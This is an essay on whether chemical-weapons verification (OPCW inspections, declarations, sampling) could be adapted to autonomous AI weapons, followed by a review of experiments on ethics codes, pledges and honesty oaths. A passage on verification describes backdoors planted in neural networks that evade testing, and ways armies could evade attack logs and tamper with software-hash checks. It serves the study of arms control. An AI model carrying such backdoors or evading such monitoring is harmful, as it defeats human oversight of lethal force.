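> AI practitioners have a responsibility to protect models, code and computing facilities against theft and diversion, and to ensure that nobody uses them for illegal, harmful or destructive purposes. They should know the laws that govern the development and supply of AI. They should report any misuse of models, research findings or computing facilities to the relevant authorities.

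The clause reads well enough, but several of its words depended on the CWC for their meaning.

| Words | What they mean for chemists | What they would mean for military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Taking chemicals or equipment unlawfully | Much the same, though nobody needs to steal a model that anyone can download |
| Diversion | Moving chemicals to a purpose the CWC forbids | Using a model outside the supplier's contract or licence |
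| Illegal | Contrary to the CWC and the national laws behind it, among others | Contrary to the laws of war or national law, which leave many disputed uses lawful |
| Harmful or destructive | Unclear for some products, but chemical weapons certainly qualify | Disputed, since weapons exist to harm and destroy |
| Misuse | At a minimum, any use the CWC forbids | Whatever the person reporting thinks is wrong |
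| Relevant authorities | Among others, the national body that each CWC member must have | Possibly the defence ministry, which may be the customer |

The term "misuse" loses the most meaning when the guidelines are applied to AI. Under the CWC's general purpose criterion, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. A chemist who finds a colleague storing a tonne of a nerve agent's ingredients, with no product to make from them, can therefore recognise a problem without a theory of just war.

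Suppose a researcher improves a language model's ability to extract facts from documents, then learns that a targeting team uses the model to compile files on individuals, with an officer approving each attack. Her employer's contract and the 2018 pledge both allow this use, but by the standard of the June 2026 statement against AI-accelerated warfare, it would be a grave misuse. Under the rewritten clause, she should report misuse, but the clause gives her no way to decide which standard is right.

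A code could supply its own definition. The last sentence might read, "They should report any use of models in weapons that select and attack people without a human deciding on the individual attack." Researchers would then know what to report, but the guideline would no longer cover other military uses. Unless national law forbids such a weapon, the authority that receives the report would have no offence to investigate, and a researcher who reveals a classified project may have committed an offence herself. By contrast, a chemist who reports a secret nerve agent laboratory in a country that has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is reporting a crime.

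## How chemical weapons are verified and whether AI weapons could be

A report of a secret nerve agent laboratory achieves little unless somebody can check it. The OPCW employs inspectors for this. They compare what states declare with what they find on site, so they don't depend on tips, and they can send samples to laboratories in several countries. A similar treaty on AI weapons would need a substitute for each of these steps.

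### What states have to declare

The general purpose criterion would be easy to abuse if inspectors had to take a government's word for its intentions. *Fundamental Provisions*, an explanation of the treaty by India's national authority, NACWC, describes the rule on types and quantities as protection against this abuse. Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient of some inks and can be turned into mustard gas in one step. An army depot with 500 tonnes of it would struggle to give the kind of innocent explanation that an ink company could easily give for a few tonnes.

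The criterion also covers poisons that the treaty's drafters never considered. In February 2026, five European governments concluded from samples of Alexei Navalny's remains that the Russian opposition leader had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a frog. Epibatidine is on none of the treaty's lists, but the OPCW's director-general replied in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people is a chemical weapon, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory.

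The lists, called schedules, determine what states must declare and how closely inspectors watch it.

| Group | Examples | Peaceful uses | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | Very few, mainly medical and protective research | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | Some industrial products | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Plastics and other mass products | 10 |
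| Other organic chemicals | Most of the industry's output | Almost everything | 130 |

The last group is included because a plant that makes pesticides may have the equipment to make nerve agents. States must declare a plant if it made more than 200 tonnes of these chemicals in the previous year, or more than 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, which are elements found in nerve agents and mustard gas. Chlorine is in none of the four groups, but using it as a weapon is still illegal.

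Companies report their figures to a national authority, which passes them to the OPCW. Britain's authority collects the figures in a secure online database and sends them through a secure exchange, according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Act annual report 2025*.

### What inspectors do

For the first 26 years, much of the inspectors' work was watching states destroy their weapons. They stayed at the destruction plants, counted shells and rockets as they went in, and checked that nothing usable came out. Eight states declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, and workers in Kentucky destroyed the last sarin rocket on 7 July 2023, according to NACWC. Some older weapons remain. By the end of January 2026, Japan had destroyed 149,378 of the 174,417 declared items that its army left behind in China.

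Routine inspections check that civilian plants are doing what their owners declared. Inspectors walk through the plant, compare its equipment and stock with the declaration, and read production records. In 2025 they carried out 200 inspections in 39 countries. The OPCW plans 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but its director-general warned in March 2026 that higher costs and worsening security might prevent it from completing even the 2026 inspections.

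These inspections cover only a small part of a large industry. If 4,000 plants in the "other" group were open to inspection and inspectors chose 130 a year at random, each plant would have about a 3% chance of a visit in any year, and a 28% chance of at least one in ten years. With those odds, a government could reasonably risk cheating at a single plant. The risk would be greater if it needed several plants, or bought ingredients from countries that declare their exports.

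Inspectors can also take samples. They bring an instrument that separates a sample into its components and identifies each by the pattern of fragments it breaks into. The software can run in a blinded mode that reports only matches with a library of chemicals relevant to the treaty, so a company can show that it has no sarin without revealing what it does make. When a finding could have serious consequences, at least two designated laboratories analyse parts of the same sample, along with clean and deliberately contaminated controls that test the laboratories.

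A member state that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on the other's territory, including at undeclared sites. The suspected state cannot refuse, but it may cover unrelated equipment. Only the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection, by a three-quarters vote of its 41 members within 12 hours. No state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. A government that requests one may have to reveal its intelligence, and if inspectors find nothing, it embarrasses itself and risks a request in return.

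### Why chemical companies let inspectors in

Damaged reputations had already made chemical companies less willing to be associated with weapons. They had another reason after Iraq used ingredients and equipment from Western firms to make mustard gas and nerve agents in the 1980s. Newspaper stories about gassed Kurdish villages named companies that had sold the goods for ordinary purposes, and governments tightened export controls on the whole industry.

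The companies' main objection to inspection was the risk to trade secrets. Industry associations dealt with this by helping to write the rules, and governments held trial inspections at working plants to find out how much inspectors needed to see. Blinded analysis and limited access came out of this bargaining. For most plants, compliance also involved only some paperwork and an occasional visit.

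American chemical companies had a commercial reason to support the treaty. Members may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it, so the companies stood to lose customers if the United States stayed out. Their association estimated that up to $600 million a year in exports was at risk and lobbied for ratification, which the Senate approved in April 1997.

AI companies have less incentive than chemical companies to cooperate with verification. A company such as Google or OpenAI has civilian customers and a reputation to protect, but a specialist drone maker may sell only to armies. Secrets are also harder to protect. A competitor could learn little about how to run a chemical plant from a few millilitres taken from its reactor, whereas a complete sample of an AI model is a copy of the product. A ban on trade in advanced chips with countries outside a treaty might persuade more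 companies to cooperate, as long as the states that make the chips had joined.

### What the system missed and what it found

Syria joined the CWC in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and other countries helped destroy them. The declaration was false. Since 2014 OPCW experts have identified 26 gaps and contradictions in it, some involving large quantities of agents and munitions. They had resolved only seven by March 2026. More than 100 locations may have been part of the programme.

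Inspectors therefore caught the lie quickly but couldn't force Bashar al-Assad's government to correct it. United Nations and OPCW investigators repeatedly concluded that Syrian forces had used sarin and chlorine, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*. The harshest penalty the OPCW's members imposed came in April 2021, when they suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office, though SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, notes that Syria remained a member.

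The inspectors made real progress only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government gave them access to sites, documents and former weapons experts. They found dozens of undeclared munitions, including bombs of the type dropped on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun in 2017, according to the United Nations (2026). In August 2026 they confirmed the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). They had not verified the destruction of any Syrian chemical munitions since 2014, L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* reports.

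Even a cooperative government can lose evidence. In August 2025, former weapons experts told inspectors about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW asked the Syrian authorities to leave the cylinders in place, but the area was too dangerous to visit until late January 2026. When the inspectors arrived, the cylinders were gone. Officials said somebody had removed them on 24 December and a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them.

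Inspections that look for military stockpiles are also unlikely to find the tiny quantity of nerve agent needed to poison someone. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the OPCW certified in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed them all. Less than six months later, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the poison. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

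The dispute in Ukraine concerns the tear gas CS, which police may use against rioters but the CWC forbids armies to use as a method of warfare. Ukraine has documented more than 14,000 cases of Russian forces using munitions with tear gas or toxic chemicals since 2022, according to a Reuters report in Dunya News, *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026). In September 2024, a drone dropped a grenade into a trench, and OPCW-designated laboratories found CS in samples that Ukrainian investigators collected afterward. In November 2026, officials from 34 countries and the EU called for an immediate end to such use. Russia denies using illegal munitions and accuses Ukraine of doing so. *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Russia's envoy called a Telegram post cited in the Ukrainian report a fabrication.

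Laboratories can show that CS was in the trench, but not who dropped it. The OPCW has a standing mandate to identify attackers only in Syria. In January 2026, its investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a gas cylinder on Kafr Zeita in 2016. For any other country, the member states would have to decide case by case whether to grant such a mandate. The OPCW also can't open an investigation on its own initiative into the allegations from Sudan's civil war.

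Trained chemists carried out these programmes. Soviet specialists developed the Novichoks at a state research institute, and Syria ran much of its programme through a government research centre. A chemist with a master's degree made the sarin that members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult released on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Other chemists may have refused to take part, but enough agreed for the programmes to go ahead.

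### What an AI weapons inspector would look for

A drone can have a camera, an explosive charge and software that recognises people. When it finds someone, it sends a picture to a soldier, who approves or rejects the attack. If an engineer changes one setting so that the drone attacks without waiting for approval whenever it loses its radio link, it becomes a lethal autonomous weapon. It still looks and weighs the same, and it came from the same factory.

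A treaty could still copy the general purpose criterion, perhaps by forbidding any system that someone develops or holds for attacking people without a human decision on each attack. But the chemical rule also includes a check on quantity, and nothing comparable exists for software. An inspector who finds 500 tonnes of thiodiglycol at an army depot has learned something about the army's plans. Counting copies of a program wouldn't tell an inspector anything similar, because one copy is enough for a million drones.

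States could declare their armed drones by model and number, and describe how each chooses its targets. Inspectors could count the drones, but they would have to trust the description. Supervised destruction would work for weapons that are useless without their autonomy, since inspectors could watch workers crush them. Deleting software would prove almost nothing, because an engineer may have kept a copy.

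Challenge inspections would lose the most effectiveness if applied to AI weapons. Chemicals leave traces, and samples from a Syrian site that inspectors visited in November 2025 still showed signs of nerve agents nearly a year after Assad fell. With an AI weapon, a soldier could restore the approval setting in minutes, long before any inspector arrived. Forensic specialists might recover old software versions from a drone's memory, but an army that expected this could replace the memory too.

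Some weapons would be easier to judge. An inspector who takes a drone apart and finds no receiver knows that nobody can approve its attacks after launch. On the battlefield, a drone that keeps chasing individual people while jammers block every radio signal is probably choosing them itself, unless it trails a fibre-optic cable to its operator. Such behaviour could expose autonomous attacks after they had begun, but not a stock of drones with autonomous targeting still switched off.

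### Chips, attack logs and code

The most developed proposals for verification concern large AI models, because companies train them on many thousands of specialised chips in data centres that are hard to hide. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that these chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model being trained. The developer would keep a record of the full training run, and inspectors would choose some chips at random and check their fingerprints against it. States would also have to track who owns the chips, since inspectors could not check those in a secret data centre.

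*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 report by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, proposes combining several such methods in six layers of checks, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices that inspectors attach to them, and reports from staff. If one layer failed, another might still catch a violation. They acknowledge that much of the technology has yet to be built or properly tested.

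These checks could show how much computing power a developer used and whether it trained the model it declared, so they might support a limit on the most powerful military models. They couldn't show whether an army later uses a permitted model to choose targets. They would also miss the drone, because its software can run on a chip much like the one in a phone.

Attack logs would address the problem more directly. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies keep a record of each attack, including what the operator saw and did. The army would keep the record secret but give the treaty body a hash of it, a short code calculated from the file. Changing even one frame of video in the record would produce a different hash. If inspectors later asked for the record, they could recalculate the hash and compare it with the one they had been given to see whether anyone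 had altered the file since.

Inspectors wouldn't need to read every attack record. If an army carried out 1% of its attacks without human approval and logged them all honestly, a random check of 300 records would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one. But an army that broke the rule would probably leave those attacks out of the log. Inspectors could look for gaps by asking the other side when and where drones had hit its troops, although that side would have a reason to exaggerate. Both armies would also have to keep the system going while at war with each other.

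Even a complete and accurate log can show only that an officer pressed a button four seconds after the picture appeared, not whether she thought about the decision, which may be the most important question. This limit matters little for a treaty as narrow as the 2018 pledge, but it matters a great deal to people who think that rapid approval has become a formality. A treaty could require a minimum time for each decision, and a log could verify that the officer waited, but not that she used the time to think.

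Inspectors could also examine the software. They would read the code, confirm that it requires approval, and record the hash of that version. A secure chip in each drone could then report the hash of whatever software was running. This would catch an ordinary update, provided that the owner couldn't tamper with the chip. Tampering would be hard to prevent, because the owner is an army with good engineers and physical possession of the drone.

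Inspectors also learn little from reading a neural network's code, because the network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers. They can test it with many inputs, but in 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone who trains a model can plant a backdoor that no practical amount of such testing will find. A drone could pass every test and still switch to autonomous attack when it receives a secret signal. The best defence is to keep the approval step outside the network, in a simple circuit that physically blocks the weapon until an operator's signal arrives. Inspectors could check this circuit on a random sample of drones, but they couldn't stop soldiers from bypassing it after the inspection.

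These methods would work best together and with a state that wanted to prove it was complying, and would be much weaker against one determined to cheat. The CWC has the same weakness, as Syria showed, but chemical inspectors could at least ask about residues and missing tonnes of chemicals.

### The talks in Geneva

The November 2026 conference in Geneva produced no treaty to verify, so no government has to solve these problems yet. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating it.

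The forum works by consensus, so 98 states were not enough. According to Løvold, who favours a treaty, delegates were considering a proposal to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" at about two in the morning on the last night, but by half past three that phrase and the word "negotiate" were gone. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules.

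A group of government experts will now draft the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Even a binding protocol might not provide for inspectors, since the convention has no equivalent of the OPCW. Løvold thinks states that want serious rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. Governments did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and finished both treaties quickly. But the United States and Russia joined neither, and a treaty on autonomous weapons without them would give inspectors no access to two of the armies that matter most.

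### Reporting from inside

AI researchers can't create an inspectorate, but some of them will know about a breach before any inspector could. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist at the Soviet institute that developed the Novichoks, was responsible for measuring traces of poison in the air and water around it to make sure that foreign spies couldn't detect its work. In September 1992 he and another chemist, Lev Fedorov, revealed in a Moscow newspaper that Russia had developed a new nerve agent while it was negotiating a ban. The security service arrested Mirzayanov the following month, and prosecutors charged him with disclosing state secrets. They dropped the case in 1994 after protests in Russia and abroad.

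No inspection had discovered the programme. Diplomats had finished the treaty's text earlier that September, and they didn't reopen it to list the new agents. Mirzayanov published chemical structures in a 2008 memoir, but governments didn't add Novichoks to Schedule 1 until 2019, after the Salisbury attack. Insiders can tell governments what to look for, but they can't make them act on the information.

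The former Syrian weapons experts told OPCW inspectors about the cylinders only after Assad had fallen, and they could hardly have done so safely while he was in power. Their silence until then suggests that a duty to report, like the one in the Hague guidelines, has little effect on people who would face prison or death for following it.

Secret AI programmes may also have fewer potential informants. A chemical weapons industry took thousands of people to build and run, while a handful of engineers could remove an approval step in an AI system. If 500 people know about a violation and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 99%. If only ten know, it falls to about 10%. In practice these decisions are not independent, since one arrest can silence everyone else, but small teams are still easier to keep quiet.

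Joseph Rotblat wanted disarmament treaties to make reporting a breach a right and a duty of every citizen, an idea he called societal verification. For AI researchers, this would require an exception to secrecy laws, so that someone who reports a banned weapon to the treaty body commits no crime. The treaty body would need the power to investigate without waiting for a government to ask, a power the OPCW lacks in cases like Sudan. Other countries would have to offer asylum and financial support to people whose own governments ignored the exception. The treaty would also have to define a breach clearly enough for an engineer to recognise one.

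Existing protections fall well short of this. SB 53, a frontier AI law that California passed in 2025, protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity. That part of the law would not protect a researcher who objected to a legal Pentagon project. American rules let intelligence staff take classified concerns to inspectors general and Congress, but not to an international body.

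A treaty body would also have to guard against false reports from rivals or resentful colleagues, and against hackers trying to identify its sources. The OPCW blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails in the months between two council sessions. But an honest engineer could tell inspectors which version of the drone's software had removed the approval step, when the army installed it and which attacks followed. Inspectors could then compare her account with the hashes the army had already submitted.

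## Experiments on whether codes and pledges change behaviour

Supporters of codes and pledges hope that a written commitment makes engineers more willing to report a banned weapon or refuse to build one, despite the personal risk this usually involves. Psychologists and management researchers have run many experiments on codes and promises, but most involved much smaller temptations, such as exaggerating a test score or evading tax in a game.

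### A test of the ACM code

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports the most direct test on people who write software. The participants were 63 third-year software engineering students and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience. Each imagined having just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The others read that the backbone was the ACM code, saw a short version of it and could open the full text.

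All participants then read the same 11 scenarios in random order. For each, they chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure. McNamara and colleagues took most of the scenarios from questions that programmers had posted online, about matters such as collecting users' data, reporting problems and being honest with customers. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's diesel cars polluted less whenever their software detected an official test.

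The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, among either students or professionals. These were the numbers willing to write the test-evading software:

| | With the ACM code | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 5 of 29 (17%) | 7 of 34 (21%) |
| Professionals | 21 of 49 (43%) | 21 of 56 (38%) |

Groups of this size can reveal only large effects. Among professionals, the share willing to write the software was about 5 percentage points higher with the code, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 13 points lower to 24 points higher. The result is therefore compatible with the code dissuading a third of the professionals who would otherwise write the software. In this scenario, the code would have had to cut the share from 38% to about 14% for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect. The effect would have had to be even larger to meet the stricter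 standard that McNamara and colleagues applied because they ran many tests.

In one scenario about intellectual property, 71% of professionals shown the code chose the first of the two actions, compared with 50% of those not shown it. If the code had no effect, a single comparison would produce a gap that large about one time in 40. But with 11 comparisons, the chance of at least one such gap is about one in four, so McNamara and colleagues were right not to count it as evidence that the code worked. The effect could still be real, but only a larger study could settle that.

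The design also left out most of what might make a code work. Participants only said what they would do, and they faced no consequences. They saw the code once, for a few minutes, with no colleagues who had accepted it and nobody to enforce it. The control group had still read that ethics was central to the company, so the experiment compared a code with a general appeal to ethics rather than with nothing.

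Only 51 of the 105 professionals had heard of ACM before the study, so most of them had never made the agreement with fellow professionals that, in Michael Davis's view, gives a code its force. The experiment tested whether reading a code helps people decide what is right, not whether a shared commitment helps them stand up to a manager.

In NC State's *Code of Ethics Doesn’t Influence Decisions of Software Developers* (2018), Emerson Murphy-Hill praised ACM for keeping its code up to date but asked what else the profession could do to promote ethical behaviour. Knowing about real cases may help. After the study's scenarios, participants could name any news stories they had recognised. None of the 19 students who mentioned Volkswagen had agreed to write the test-evading software, compared with 12 of the other 44 students.

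People may learn more from an infamous example than from a principle. But students who follow news about corporate scandals may also care more about ethics to begin with, and a student who had just agreed to cheat might have chosen not to mention Volkswagen. Only one professional mentioned the scandal, so responses from the professionals, the larger group, can't help decide between these explanations.

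### Having a company code and enforcing it

Research on company codes is much more extensive. *The Effectiveness of Business Codes* (Kaptein and Schwartz, 2008) reviewed 79 empirical studies. It classified 35% as finding that codes work, 16% as finding a weak positive relationship, 33% as finding no significant relationship and 14% as mixed. One study found that codes could do harm.

A count like this gives a poor estimate of how well codes work, because a small survey counts as much as a large one. The methods also varied. About 61% of the studies relied on surveys of people's perceptions of what happened at work, and these tended to give the most favourable results. In one survey from 1980, 91% of managers were satisfied with their own company's code. Only five of the 79 studies used laboratory experiments, and only four used more or less objective records, such as legal actions against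 companies.

Even studies that use objective records can give misleading results. One of the studies compared 485 American manufacturers and found that codes had at most a slight, statistically insignificant effect on how often federal agencies took civil action against them. Kaptein and Schwartz point out that a company may adopt a code because it fears legal action. If so, companies with codes would have started with worse records than the others, and the comparison could hide any improvement the codes produced.

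Following one organisation over time avoids this problem but creates others. Six months after Amsterdam's Schiphol airport introduced a code, damage to company vehicles had fallen by 25%. This is encouraging, and the damage matters to the company, but without a similar airport for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the fall the code caused.

One of the older experiments tested how people respond to pressure from a manager, which many engineers asked to do military work would face. Participants imagined that their boss had made a major calculation error in a report and wanted them to sign the report and destroy the correct figures. Some learned that the company's code did not cover such a situation, while others learned that it promised amnesty to an employee who told the boss's superior the truth. The two groups' decisions differed by only 3%.

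The researchers concluded that codes were not really effective. Kaptein and Schwartz reply that the experiment showed only that the boss had more influence than the code. Their objection is fair if the question is whether codes ever help. But it gives little reason to expect a code to help engineers refuse a project that their employer has already accepted, because the code would have to outweigh the boss's influence.

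Penalties seem to matter more than a code's wording. In a 1987 experiment that Kaptein and Schwartz describe, students worked through a simulated in-tray of business problems, and codes affected their decisions only if sanctions were attached. A 1994 survey by the Ethics Resource Center, an American non-profit, found that employees had a worse view of ethics at their workplace if the company had a code but did nothing to support it, and a better view if the company also provided training and an ethics office. One plausible reason is that an unsupported code looks like an attempt to protect the company rather than to change it.

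Two large reviews linked enforcement of ethics codes to better behaviour but differed on whether simply having a code helps. In 2010, Jennifer Kish-Gephart and colleagues combined more than 30 years of research on unethical decisions at work. They found that merely having a code had no detectable effect, while enforcing it was associated with fewer unethical choices. *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime* (Schell-Busey, 2009) found significant positive effects of codes, enforcement and support from top managers. Schell-Busey recommended relying mainly on persuasion and keeping sanctions for cases that need a stronger deterrent.

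The finding on enforcement is the more secure of the two, but according to *Good apples in good barrels*, the meta-analytic evidence for it comes from a limited number of studies. Much research on company codes also relies on employees' own reports. People who work for honest managers may see both more enforcement and less misconduct, even if the enforcement achieves little. An employee who has seen a colleague get away with misconduct will also probably conclude that the company doesn't enforce its rules.

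Kaptein (2011), in *Toward Effective Codes*, tried to separate some of these influences. He looked at a code's content, how often and how well the company communicated it, and whether senior and local managers supported it. Together with the existence of a code, these factors explained 32% of the unethical behaviour people had observed. Having a code explained very little by itself, and under some conditions codes were counterproductive.

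This makes the computing societies' codes less likely to restrain military work. A company can enforce its code by dismissing people, and it employs the managers who have to set an example. ACM and IEEE have neither power, and their record gives members little reason to expect penalties for weapons work. An AI company's own policy comes closer to meeting the conditions in which codes seem to work, as long as its executives want to keep the policy.

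### Reminders and signatures

A pledge might work even without penalties if people dislike thinking of themselves as dishonest. In 2008, Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely proposed that many people cheat only as much as they can while still feeling honest. If so, reminding people of their moral standards just before they are tempted should reduce cheating. Their experiment with the Ten Commandments became one of the best-known demonstrations of this idea.

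In one experiment, 229 participants had four minutes to search grids of numbers for pairs that add up to 10. Beforehand, some tried to recall the Ten Commandments and others tried to recall ten books they had read at school. Half of the participants could cheat, because they kept the grids and handed in only their own count of how many they had solved. Two people chosen at random would receive $10 for each grid they reported solving.

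Among participants who could cheat, those who recalled books reported solving 4.22 grids on average, and those who recalled the Commandments reported 2.77. Participants who couldn't cheat solved about three, whichever list they recalled, so recalling the Commandments seemed to have eliminated cheating. The difference of 1.45 grids was almost half a standard deviation, which is large for such a small intervention.

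Ten years later, Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* (2018), using a protocol the original researchers had approved. Their main analysis covered 4,674 students in 19 laboratories. Participants who recalled the Commandments reported 0.11 *more* grids than those who recalled books, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more. Results in individual laboratories ranged from 0.37 fewer to 1.19 more, a spread no wider than chance would produce. The average religiousness of a laboratory's participants made no significant difference.

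These results rule out an effect close to the original one in this task. They are less informative about whether a reminder works on people who are strongly tempted, because there was very little cheating to prevent. After recalling books, students who could cheat reported only 0.15 more grids than students who couldn't, compared with 1.16 more in the original experiment. The temptation was also weak, since with 229 participants and two winners, each falsely reported grid was worth about nine cents on average.

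The signature case is worse, because various government agencies acted on the result. Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012), in *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports*, reported that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed a declaration of truthfulness at the top instead of the bottom. The proposed explanation was again that the signature brought ethics to mind at the right moment. The agencies moved the signature on their forms, a change that costs almost nothing.

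All five of the original researchers, with two others, later published *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020). They found no benefit from signing first in five related experiments with 4,559 participants. They then closely repeated one of the 2012 experiments, with a large sample and a plan registered in advance, and failed to reproduce the original result.

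In August 2021, the blog Data Colada published evidence of fabricated data in the 2012 paper's field experiment with a car insurer. The journal's retraction notice is dated 13 September 2021, according to *Living #100* (Mazar, 2023), a note on a website where researchers account for the data in their joint papers. The failed replications matter more than the fabrication for anyone designing a pledge, because they would count against the method even if all the original data had been genuine.

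The discredited claim was about where people should sign a form. People who sign at the bottom also promise to be truthful, so comparing the two positions doesn't show whether making a promise helps. Testing that requires comparing people who make a promise with people who don't.

### Oaths that did reduce cheating

Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, tested 21 honesty oaths that 44 researchers had proposed, evaluated and selected. The 21,506 participants, in Britain and the United States, played an online game in which they could gain real money by evading tax. Some took one of the oaths before playing, and others took none. If the groups were of equal size, each had nearly 1,000 people.

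Zickfeld and colleagues report that ten of the 21 oaths significantly improved tax compliance, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points. That is far more than chance would produce. If none of the oaths did anything, about one of the 21 would appear to have a significant effect at the usual 5% level, and that effect would be as likely to look harmful as helpful. The estimate for the best oath is probably somewhat too high, because the largest of several estimates tends to be inflated by chance.

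This is the strongest experimental evidence that words alone can change behaviour. It also shows that wording matters, because 11 of the oaths had no significant benefit even though experts had selected them. According to Prague University of Economics and Business' *Management summary Research Study*, neither experts nor laypeople could reliably predict which oaths would work best, although the experts did somewhat better. People who draft pledges for AI researchers are probably no better at this. They could test several versions before publishing one, since an online experiment costs little compared with years of campaigning for a text that doesn't work.

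Some professions already use oaths. IESE Business School's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025) mentions the MBA Oath, for business graduates, and the Dutch Banker's Oath, and describes earlier research on whether oaths work as mixed. Bank employees in the Netherlands have to take the Dutch oath, so researchers who study it don't have to worry that only the most scrupulous bankers chose to take it.

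The Netherlands extended its bankers' oath to ordinary bank staff in 2015, together with a disciplinary system under which a board can punish them for breaking the rules. If bankers behaved better afterwards, the cause could be the promise, the threat of punishment or the tighter bank regulation that followed the financial crisis. Isolating the effect of the promise would require a further test, such as reminding a randomly chosen group of bankers about their oath before they advise customers.

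### Why signers may differ before they sign

The effect of a voluntary pledge is hard to measure because most people who sign a promise not to build autonomous weapons already object to them. Since most respondents to the 2019 survey of AI researchers strongly opposed such work, a campaign could collect thousands of signatures without changing anyone's mind. If signers later refused weapons work more often than their colleagues, that alone would not show that the pledge had influenced them.

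Suppose that 300 of 1,000 researchers sign a pledge, and that all 1,000 later receive an offer of weapons work.

| | Would refuse if there were no pledge | Refuse with the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 300 signers | 90% | 92% |
| 700 others | 50% | 50% |

An observer sees only the last column and finds that signers are 42 percentage points more likely to refuse. The pledge accounts for 2 of those points. The other 40 would have been there anyway. In general,

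observed difference = effect of the pledge on signers + difference that would have existed without it.

Researchers can reduce the bias from pre-existing differences between signers and non-signers by comparing people of the same age, field and employer. They can't be sure of removing it, because the most important difference is how strongly people feel about weapons, which is hard to measure. Asking signers about their views before and after signing doesn't solve this, since people may sign when their views are already changing.

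The main finding of *Good apples in good barrels* is that conscientious people respond more to the enforcement of a code. If conscientious people are also more likely to sign, then a pledge with penalties might work well on its signers but have much less effect if a professional body imposed it on everyone.

A cleaner method is to choose at random who is invited to sign. In a hypothetical experiment with 2,000 researchers, 1,000 are invited, 300 of them sign, and nobody else does. Later, 62% of the invited group refuse a military project, compared with 59% of the uninvited group. The comparison must include everyone invited, whether or not they signed, because only the full groups were alike at the start. The invitation therefore raised refusals by 3 percentage points. If it affected only those who signed, the pledge raised refusals among signers by 3 ÷ 0.3 = 10 percentage points.

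That condition might not hold, because a letter about autonomous weapons could make people think about the issue even if they throw it away. The uninvited group should therefore receive a similar letter that describes the arguments without asking for a promise. The study would also have to be larger, with about 4,200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3 points. Researchers could reduce that number by asking only people who are undecided about military work, since the pledge can have little effect on those who would refuse anyway.

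Refusals are also difficult to measure. Nobody keeps a record of the job offers that engineers turn down. For academics, researchers could check public lists of defence grants and the funding acknowledgements in published papers, but a professor might be missing from both because she never applied or because the agency rejected her. Researchers would also have to read the project descriptions to separate medical research from missile guidance.

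Randomising individuals could also underestimate a pledge's effect. Supporters hope that a pledge will work partly by changing what a whole community considers respectable. If it does, it will also influence uninvited people who work with someone who was invited. Inviting entire departments or laboratories, chosen at random, would capture more of this influence, but it would require many more participants because people in one department tend to think alike.

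Self-selection matters less if a pledge is meant to help people coordinate. In the game with ten specialists, a specialist should refuse only if there is at least a 40% chance that two others will refuse with her. If the two are ordinary colleagues who each have a 50% chance of refusing, the chance that both refuse is 25%. If they are signers who each have a 90% chance, it is 81%, and she should join them. Knowing who signed helps her even if signing did not change the signers' behaviour.

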